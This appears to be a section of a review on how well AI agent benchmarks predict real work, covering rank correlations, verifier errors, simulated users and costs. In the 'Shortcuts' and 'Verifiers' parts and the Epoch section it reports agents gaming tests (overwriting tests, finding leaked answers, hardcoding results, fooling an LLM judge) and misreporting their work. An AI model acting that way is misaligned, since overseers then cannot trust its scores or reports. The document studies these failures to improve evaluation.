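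A safer test would have the rebooking agent search the airline's live website through a connection that blocks purchases and messages, then make the booking on a self-hosted copy. The agent would use current pages and fares without spending anyone's money. The test would still miss problems that occur only at the live checkout, such as an unexpected offer of travel insurance or a bank's security check.

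## Comparisons of test scores with real work

Even tests on live websites differ from real work, because researchers choose the tasks and nobody depends on the results. Measuring a test's predictive validity requires both test scores and real work results for the same agents. Few researchers have collected both, so much of the evidence comes from substitutes such as hidden test tasks and samples of office work.

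### How to measure predictive validity

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the agents in the two sets of results. For each agent, d is the difference between its two ranks. With n agents and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

The table includes agents A and B from the earlier example about departure boards, along with three weaker agents. A is the better planner and B is the better reader.

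| Agent | Text-only score | Rebookings completed | Rank on the test | Rank at the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 80% | 76% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 55% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 60% | 45% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 50% | 30% | 5 | 5 |

Only A and B swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Despite this high correlation, a travel company that picked the agent with the highest test score would get a success rate four points lower than the best agent's.

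The coefficient also depends on which agents are included. For A, B and C alone it is 0.5, and for A and B alone it is −1. A sample that ranges from very weak to very strong models can make a test look predictive even if it can't separate the best two or three, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. The text-only test in the example overstates success by 14.4 points on average, and ρ would still be 0.9 if every agent completed half as many rebookings. Before letting an agent book without supervision, the company would need to compare test scores with deployment outcomes, such as the share of bookings that staff had to correct.

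Such outcomes are hard to obtain, so researchers often use held-out tasks, which play no part in the first ranking. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose three versions for agents that help maintain industrial equipment:

- Hide a random part of the benchmark and check whether the ranking on the rest matches the ranking on the hidden part.
- Hide a whole category. For example, rank the agents on chillers and other machines, then test them on hydraulic pumps.
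- Reword the tasks without changing their meaning, by renaming a machine, expressing the dates differently or adding irrelevant details.

The second and third versions are closer to deployment than the first, but all three are confined to one benchmark. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to real outcomes, such as how often operators override an agent.

### Rankings that depend on what the average contains

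Patel and colleagues argue that agents with the same average score can differ in ways that matter to users. They draw on 14 projects that extended AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Several of these projects came from one Columbia University course.

One project compared two ways of giving an agent background knowledge. Looking up documents once gave 50% to 68% accuracy and took 9 to 20 seconds. Searching repeatedly gave about 90% accuracy but took 114 to 146 seconds. Repeated searching would rank first on an accuracy leaderboard, but an operator who needs an answer within 30 seconds could not use it.

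Another project tested a model with its reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the share of clear answers from 61% to 92% and lowered the share with invented facts from 12% to 5%, but it did not improve data retrieval and made the agent take 21.5% longer. Whether reasoning raises an agent's rank therefore depends on how much weight the average gives to clarity, data retrieval and speed.

The evidence on whether rankings transfer comes mainly from a competition with 149 teams. Its organizers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again in a hidden evaluation. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 entries in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 entries in the execution track.

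The second figure is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which includes both a strong reversal and moderate agreement. The planning result is more certain and shows that the public ranking carried useful information. But the average score was 11.3 points lower in the hidden evaluation, and the 20 entries had only eight different public scores, so many were tied on the leaderboard.

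Patel and colleagues would count a correlation of 0.85 or more as good transfer. The ranking of agents A to E would meet that standard even though it puts the wrong agent first. They therefore add a second condition based on how often one of the top three agents drops out of the top five on held-out tasks.

Exgentic, a study that compared general-purpose agents on six benchmarks, found rank correlations between benchmarks of 0.32 to 0.85. This is evidence that the best agent on one set of tasks may not be the best on another.

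Other results in the paper concern success rates rather than rankings. On PHMForge, a set of 99 tasks about predicting machine faults, agents solved 84.1% of tasks on bearings and 42.7% on motors. Success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were as vague as an operator's might be. These drops matter for deployment, but if every agent lost the same amount, the leaderboard order would still be correct.

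As a remedy, Patel and colleagues propose a score for each agent configuration c, meaning a model together with its scaffold and settings:

PV(c) = αȲ − βσ − γIQR

Ȳ is the average score on the benchmark, σ measures how much the configuration's rank varies across the kinds of held-out task, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scores on single tasks. The researchers have not yet chosen the weights α, β and γ. The last term would be oddly sensitive on pass-or-fail tasks, where raising a configuration's pass rate from 74% to 76% would reduce its IQR from 1 to 0 and remove the full penalty.

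Only one of the 14 projects added images, in 22 visual-inspection tasks. The paper therefore provides evidence mostly about text and sensor data, and it doesn't show whether text-only rankings remain valid when agents have to interpret images.

### A fixed planning test and two executable environments

Sun and colleagues found that models act better after revising their plans, a result more favorable to fixed tests. Their Agent Planning Benchmark has 4,209 cases, some with images or video, and a model judges the written plans without carrying them out. They checked the effect on actions using 200 tasks each from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In both environments, agents call working tools and talk to a simulated user.

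Each of three models acted directly, acted after writing a plan, and acted after revising its plan using the benchmark's criteria. Comparing revised plans with unrevised ones controls for the benefit of having a plan, but not for the extra thinking involved in revising it.

This experiment tests whether the benchmark's criteria can improve an agent, while the competition tests whether a leaderboard ranks agents in the right order. The two results are compatible because a checklist can make every agent better without showing which one is best.

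In the scores that Sun and colleagues published, ranking the 12 models by complete plans gives nearly the same order as ranking them by single next steps, with a correlation of 0.98 by the formula above. Both formats are fixed questions, so this does not show that the ranking would hold in live action.

Some tasks are impossible because the model can't access the necessary image or video, and the correct response is to refuse. The ranking of models by how often they refused these tasks is almost unrelated to their ranking by complete plans, with a correlation of about 0.07. Gemini 3 Pro was second of the 12 models at complete plans, with 71.3% correct, but refused only 16% of the impossible tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller model, wrote correct plans only 22.5% of the time but refused 84%. A high refusal rate doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.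 But a traveler whose photo failed to upload would be safer with an agent that detected that it was missing.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared models on tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October that tested six models on 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model got one attempt per task, without human help.

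In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the models' work by the standards that Epoch applies to people. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that they finished 65% of the work.

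Some failures came from the model's poor judgment about its own work. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could easily miss this mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. But on tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

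The October leaders had shown the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index, but the two did about equally well on the work tasks. In both rounds, the index was a poor guide to how the top two models differed on the work tasks. It may still be useful over a wider range of ability, since open-weight models struggled in October even with well-defined tasks.

A difference of 17 points is probably not all due to chance, although the sample is small. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error would be about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from a few points to around 30.

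The October tasks involved images to some extent. The models had to study examples of Epoch's graphics and design new ones, and Fable 5.1 put so much information into one chart that it was hard to read. The tasks also required many steps, and each action changed what the agent saw next. But there is no sign that Epoch changed the facts or the request while a model was working, as DynaRev does, or that working slowly put a model at a disadvantage.

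The 17-point gap is therefore more likely to reflect a difference in handling open-ended work, and it does not measure how much images or changing information reduce an agent's performance. In October, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting results. In November, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is also a reason to have people grade the work.

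The average may understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually completed acceptably on the first try. Staff now partly automate that task.

### Other samples of professional work

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same two models in the opposite order on a different set of 206 professional tasks. The tasks, made with 14 specialized data companies, covered fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

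Two models can also swap ranks within a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an earlier version of Epoch's overall scores, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. An employer who used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

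These disagreements show that "real work" is not a single criterion, not that either Epoch or GDPx measures work badly. A test has to forecast performance in a particular kind of job, and one that forecasts performance in legal research well may forecast it poorly in graphic design.

The Remote Labor Index depends much more on images, sound and video. It consists of real freelance projects, including architecture, 3D models and animation. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. When the benchmark was released, the best agent had reached 2.5%.

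Epoch's 65% gives credit for each requirement a model meets, while the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% counts only projects that a client would accept, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of working with images. By the stricter standard, the October leaders' success rate at Epoch would have been zero. The newer results on the Remote Labor Index also used stronger scaffolds, so better models are not the only reason for the rise.

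### A simulated shop and a real one

Researchers have run a shop both as a simulation and as a real business, which allows a more direct comparison. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published the simulation, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices, and a formula determines how much customers buy. The agent receives all information as text.

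The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. Agents sometimes treated goods as delivered when they had not arrived, and acted on the mistake for a long time. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

Later that spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the agent chose products, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, while people stocked the shelves. In about a month, the shop's value fell from around $1,000 to under $800.

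Some of the real agent's failures had already appeared in the simulation, where agents also acted on false beliefs about their own situation and were slow to correct them. The real agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and later promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer.

Anthropic's staff persuaded the agent to hand out discounts and free items. When one of them asked for a tungsten cube, the agent began stocking metal cubes and sold them below cost. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. Vending-Bench's simulated customers could not bargain or make requests, so even a perfect score would not have shown that an agent could resist customers who did. When Wang and colleagues replaced InteractiveBench's simulated person with real people, the results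 stayed similar, but those people were following the agent's advice rather than trying to get something from it.

Andon Labs made the simulation harder in November 2025. Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

Anthropic reported on a second phase of Project Vend in December 2025. The shop had newer Claude models, better records of costs and customers, and a rule requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making promises. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But the agent was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. The agent also offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage. A simulation that scores only the final balance would not penalize either mistake.

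The models, tools and rules all changed between the phases, so the results don't show which change stopped the losses. Project Vend also can't show whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly, because only Claude models ran the shop. The project is most useful for finding kinds of failure that the simulation left out.

### Screen tasks in 2025 and 2026

Results in other domains used to be an especially poor guide to how well models would do tasks on a screen. In July 2025, METR compared models' time horizons across several domains. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. The best models had time horizons of an hour or more on many reasoning and programming benchmarks, but only about two minutes on OSWorld and WebArena, which require operating a computer or a website. METR suspected that poor tools for controlling the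 screen were partly to blame, so the gap may not have been due to the models' visual ability alone.

Newer results suggest that agents have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are the agents' times, so they can't be compared directly with METR's two minutes of human work, but they show that agents can now keep operating a computer for much longer than a few clicks.

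Mantell and Stewart describe similar progress in the card game Slay the Spire, which a model plays by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at that difficulty but only 17% at the hardest setting, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

The game is nearly ten years old, so the models may have learned its strategy from their training data. To check this, Epoch also used a sequel from 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players won about 95%. Prior knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain all of the progress. Both games wait for the player's next move, so these results are not evidence of how well the models would do on a screen that keeps changing.

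## Errors in the dynamic tests themselves

A test can use real software, changing data and long tasks and still give the wrong score. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) name two conditions for a correct score. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test's makers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the verifier accepts a run if and only if the agent completed the task.

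Suppose the stranded traveler's airline has no seats left tonight. If the task still requires a booking for tonight, the task is invalid because even a perfect agent would fail. If the agent books a seat for tomorrow and the verifier accepts it because it checks only the destination, the outcome is invalid.

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how their makers reported results.

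The airline half of τ-bench had one of the largest errors. In 38% of its tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies therefore scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent must have completed some of the possible tasks and made forbidden changes in some of the impossible ones. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show this without further testing.

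Test makers can catch such errors before release. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. Running an agent that does nothing takes equally little effort and can catch tasks that are too easy to pass. InteractiveBench passed both checks.

### OSWorld's tasks

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual computer running Linux and asks it to do things like adding page numbers to a document. When Xie and colleagues released it in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. Epoch AI later examined the 361 tasks that most testers use and found serious errors in about 10% of them.

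Some verifiers are too strict and others are too lenient. In one task, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the verifier also requires noon, which isn't in the instructions. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" in a spreadsheet, and the verifier accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Many other instructions are ambiguous but not wrong. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether a request to align a text box was clear enough to be fair.

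About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one task, a search for a cheap New York hotel, the verifier looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had already broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. The 13 tasks make up 28% of the section, so the loss could be that large only if the agent had done all of them correctly. Over all 361 tasks, the 13 broken ones could lower a score by at most 3.6 points.

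Epoch AI also found that many OSWorld tasks can be done partly or entirely without the graphical interface, the windows and buttons that a person would use. About 15% need only a terminal, where the agent types commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs, such as a Python script that fills the blank cells of a spreadsheet. A model's OSWorld score can therefore rise because the model has become better at programming, even if it is no better at reading a screen.

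OSWorld's developers corrected most of the instructions and checks in a July 2025 update called OSWorld-Verified. By the time of Epoch AI's review, they had changed about another 10% of the instructions. The 10% error rate describes the version after the main update. The corrections make the test more accurate, but they also make scores from different dates harder to compare, because fixing an impossible task raises scores even if no model has improved.

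Scores are now far above the original human result. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 7, lists 90.2% for the best agent and 86.0% for a single run of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5 was 85.0%, according to R&D World (2026). The official Fable 5 result is in a category without a separate tool for running code. This makes heavy use of scripts less likely but still possible, since Epoch AI saw some models without such a tool install programming packages anyway.

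The gap between 90.2% and 86.0% is about 15 tasks, and a 10% error rate would mean about 36 faulty tasks. The test can therefore no longer rank the best agents reliably unless the later corrections removed most of the errors.

Its successor, *OSWorld2.0*, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI explains that each task has many weighted checkpoints, so an agent can get a partial score without finishing. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, which fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks, and notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. The 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score, not the share of tasks it completed.

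### Unclear instructions and procedures

Two teams can also get different scores for the same agent because they run the test differently. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people examine all 643 tasks in WebVoyager, the live-website test on which several agents had scored near 90%.

Some instructions were ambiguous. "Book a highly-rated hotel" sounds like a request to make a reservation, but the intended task was only to find a hotel. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed, so each team had to choose new ones. A date several months ahead can be harder to select, because the agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. The tester's location also matters, because websites may show European visitors a cookie banner that American visitors never see.

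Teams also counted different tasks. Browser Use's developers reported 89% on 588 tasks after leaving out 55 that they called impossible, although Akkil and colleagues considered many of those 55 merely difficult. If the agent had failed all 55, its score on the full test would have been about 81%. The developers also rechecked by hand only the runs that their automatic judge had not accepted, so they could find successes it had missed but not failures it had accepted.

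Akkil and colleagues rewrote the test to remove these differences. Each of its 535 tasks names the website to use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and testers may repeat a run after a website outage but not after the agent's own error. Two reviewers judge every run by written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

On Akkil and colleagues' version of the benchmark, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for the original. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. Unclear instructions and procedures probably explain part of the 18-point drop, but Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counted answers from other websites as failures. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks from its own test.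 Because the two tests differed in all these ways at once, the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

### Verifiers

Gaia2, the simulated-phone benchmark, has one of the strictest verifiers. For each scenario, human annotators write a reference solution containing only the actions that change something, such as sending an email. The agent can read as much as it likes without affecting its score. The verifier of Froger and colleagues then works as follows:

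1. It checks that the agent used each state-changing tool exactly as often as the reference solution does.
2. It pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Code compares details that must be exact, such as which email the agent answered. A language model judges details that can vary, such as the wording of the reply.
3. It checks that the agent took every action after the ones it depends on, and at the right time if the task sets one.

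The run succeeds only if every reference action has a match. In the streaming-password scenario, the agent may search any number of chats, but it has to forward the right password to the father after the mother's email arrives.

Froger and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs. They also tested a simpler verifier, a language model that made the whole judgment from the success criteria and all the agent's actions.

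| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the verifier accepted. The figures in the bottom row imply that about 31% of the runs succeeded but the model alone accepted about 48%, which would have overstated the average success rate by roughly 17 points.

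The Gaia2 verifier is accurate partly because it defines success narrowly. It rejects a message sent through the Messages app if the reference solution uses the Chats app. It also fails an agent that puts an event in the wrong place in the calendar and then corrects it. Froger and colleagues see this as an advantage, since some mistakes matter even after they are corrected. But Gaia2 therefore gives no credit for the ability to repair a wrong change, which can matter a lot in long tasks.

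The part of the verifier that relies on a language model can also be exploited. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with long strings of meaningless code, which the judge accepted as correct. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

Live websites rarely allow a reference solution, so Xue and colleagues built WebJudge to evaluate agents on Online-Mind2Web. WebJudge gives a language model the task, the agent's actions and its screenshots. The model lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating, then scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the useful ones. It then decides whether the agent met the requirements. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because agents often claim things that the screenshots do not support.

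The table compares the success rates that people assigned with those from WebJudge, using two different models as the judge.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
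| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Using o4-mini, WebJudge matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs. WebVoyager's older judge matched them on 78.7% using the same model and 73.9% using GPT-4o. Both judges were well below the 98% for Gaia2's verifier.

A judge's average score can also look more accurate than its individual verdicts, because wrongly rejected successes and wrongly accepted failures cancel out. WebJudge with o4-mini scored Operator only 3 points too low, but it disagreed with people on about 49 of the 300 runs. It must have rejected about 29 successes and accepted about 20 failures. The errors canceled out less for Claude Computer Use 3.7, whose score was 9 points too low. A judge like this can distinguish Operator from Browser Use, but not two agents whose scores are a few points apart.

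Code sometimes judges runs less accurately than a model does. Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on a collection of runs that another team had labeled. Of Claude 3.7's WebArena runs, people accepted 55.1%, WebJudge with GPT-4o accepted 52.6%, and WebArena's own rules accepted 30.8%. The rules evidently rejected many correct results. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite error in WebArena, where the verifier accepted empty answers to some tasks, and estimate that its flaws raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. A verifier can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. Checking a sample of accepted and rejected runs by hand would show which error is more common.

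### Simulated users

A language model that plays the user can omit a requirement or give a wrong detail, and the agent may then fail because of that error. It can also help the agent too much by revealing something that a real customer would not have mentioned. Replacing the model with people on a sample of tasks, as in InteractiveBench, checks for these errors directly, provided that the people behave as real users would.

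Gaia2 uses user messages written in advance to avoid the unpredictability of users, but a message written for a successful run may make no sense after a mistake. Froger and colleagues therefore run the verifier at the end of each turn and send the next message only if the agent has done everything right so far. A real user might complain about a mistake and so help the agent correct it, but the agent never gets that complaint in these runs. For scenarios whose reference solutions are secret, the next message is sent regardless of what the agent has done.

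The scripts also limit what the Ambiguity scores measure. In one scenario, the user asks for a yoga session on each of six evenings and adds, "Ask me in case there are conflicts." The annotators' guidelines require such a hint because real users differ in how often they want an agent to ask. The score therefore shows whether an agent finds a conflict when told to look for one, but not whether it would check without being told.

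### Shortcuts

An agent with access to files or the internet may be able to get the answer without doing the task. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, stored its tests in a password-protected archive on the same computer as the agent. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report shortcuts that agents took in practice. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, and used a language model to search some of the logs for suspicious behavior. In eight runs of AssistantBench, a web-research test, the agent found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, or in a paper. In two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass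 the tests.

The logs also showed errors by the people who built the tests. One of τ-bench's official scaffolds contained examples from the benchmark, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results. In three other benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed runs. These obstacles did not always cause the failure, but a score alone would not show that they had occurred.

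Evaluators can also use logs to distinguish failures that a benchmark scores the same. An agent that gives up on a booking and one that pays with the wrong credit card both get zero, though the traveler would much prefer that the agent give up. Kapoor and colleagues found cases of agents using the wrong card.

The main remedies are to deny the agent access to the answers and to read the logs. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) describes a benchmark that does both. One agent does the research, another scores it on data the first cannot access, and a third searches the logs for cheating. The researchers checked the third agent's judgments against those of people. This check matters because the agent could make the same kinds of mistakes as any other judge.

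### Chance and cost

Even a test with perfect tasks and a perfect verifier gives an uncertain score if it has few tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent completes half of 20 tasks, the size of one InteractiveBench family, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 28% to 72%. If it completes half of 300 tasks, the size of Online-Mind2Web, the interval runs from 44% to 56%. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side of 50% would require about 2,400 tasks.

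Running each task several times improves precision less than adding new tasks. Froger and colleagues ran most models three times on Gaia2's 160 scenarios per capability, and report that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.9% on Execution tasks, with a standard error of 2.3 points. That standard error matches the formula for 480 independent tasks. But if the model got the same result every time it ran a given scenario, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 3.9 points. The correct standard error for estimating performance on new scenarios lies between these two values.

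Automated judges also add a little variation. When Xue and colleagues used WebJudge with GPT-4o to score the same agent runs three times, the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points.

The cost of testing on a larger sample depends heavily on the agent. On Online-Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser Use. The two agents' accuracy differed by only two percentage points, or about six tasks. At these prices, 2,400 tasks would cost about $1,400 with the first agent and $12,600 with the second.

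High costs also leave gaps in the comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Their cheapest benchmark, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost an average of $13 per evaluation. They recommend publishing each agent's cost next to its accuracy. More reasoning failed to raise accuracy in 21 of their 36 comparisons, so spending more did not reliably improve results.

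### Compared with the errors in static tests

Static tests avoid many of these problems because they don't rely on changeable websites or simulated users. Their stored answers can still be wrong, and Epoch AI considers OSWorld's 10% error rate typical of AI benchmarks. But a wrong answer stays the same for every model until somebody corrects it. A website redesign affects only the agents tested afterward, so it can make a newer agent look worse than an older one.

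Static tests are more vulnerable to memorization than interactive ones, where an agent that knows the answer often still has to make a booking or edit a file. But tests on live websites can be vulnerable too. Akkil and colleagues judged that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks, such as finding the 100-meter world record, needed only common knowledge or a simple search.

The remedies for these two problems partly conflict. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a test's environment when it is released and advise against relying on live websites. This prevents broken checks, but it lets developers train on a test that doesn't change. New or secret questions reduce memorization, but scores on different questions are harder to compare. For live tests, Akkil and colleagues suggest formally removing any task that becomes impossible and recalculating all earlier scores without it. This requires testers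 to keep and publish the result for every task, because earlier scores can't be recalculated from an average alone.

Errors in dynamic tests can lower a score as well as raise it, unlike memorization, which can only raise it. If an agent does worse on a dynamic test than on a static one, the static score may be inflated, or the dynamic test may be rejecting correct work. For example, an agent that did well on stored web pages but failed OSWorld's broken Chrome tasks would have seemed unable to handle live websites, even if it had done everything right.
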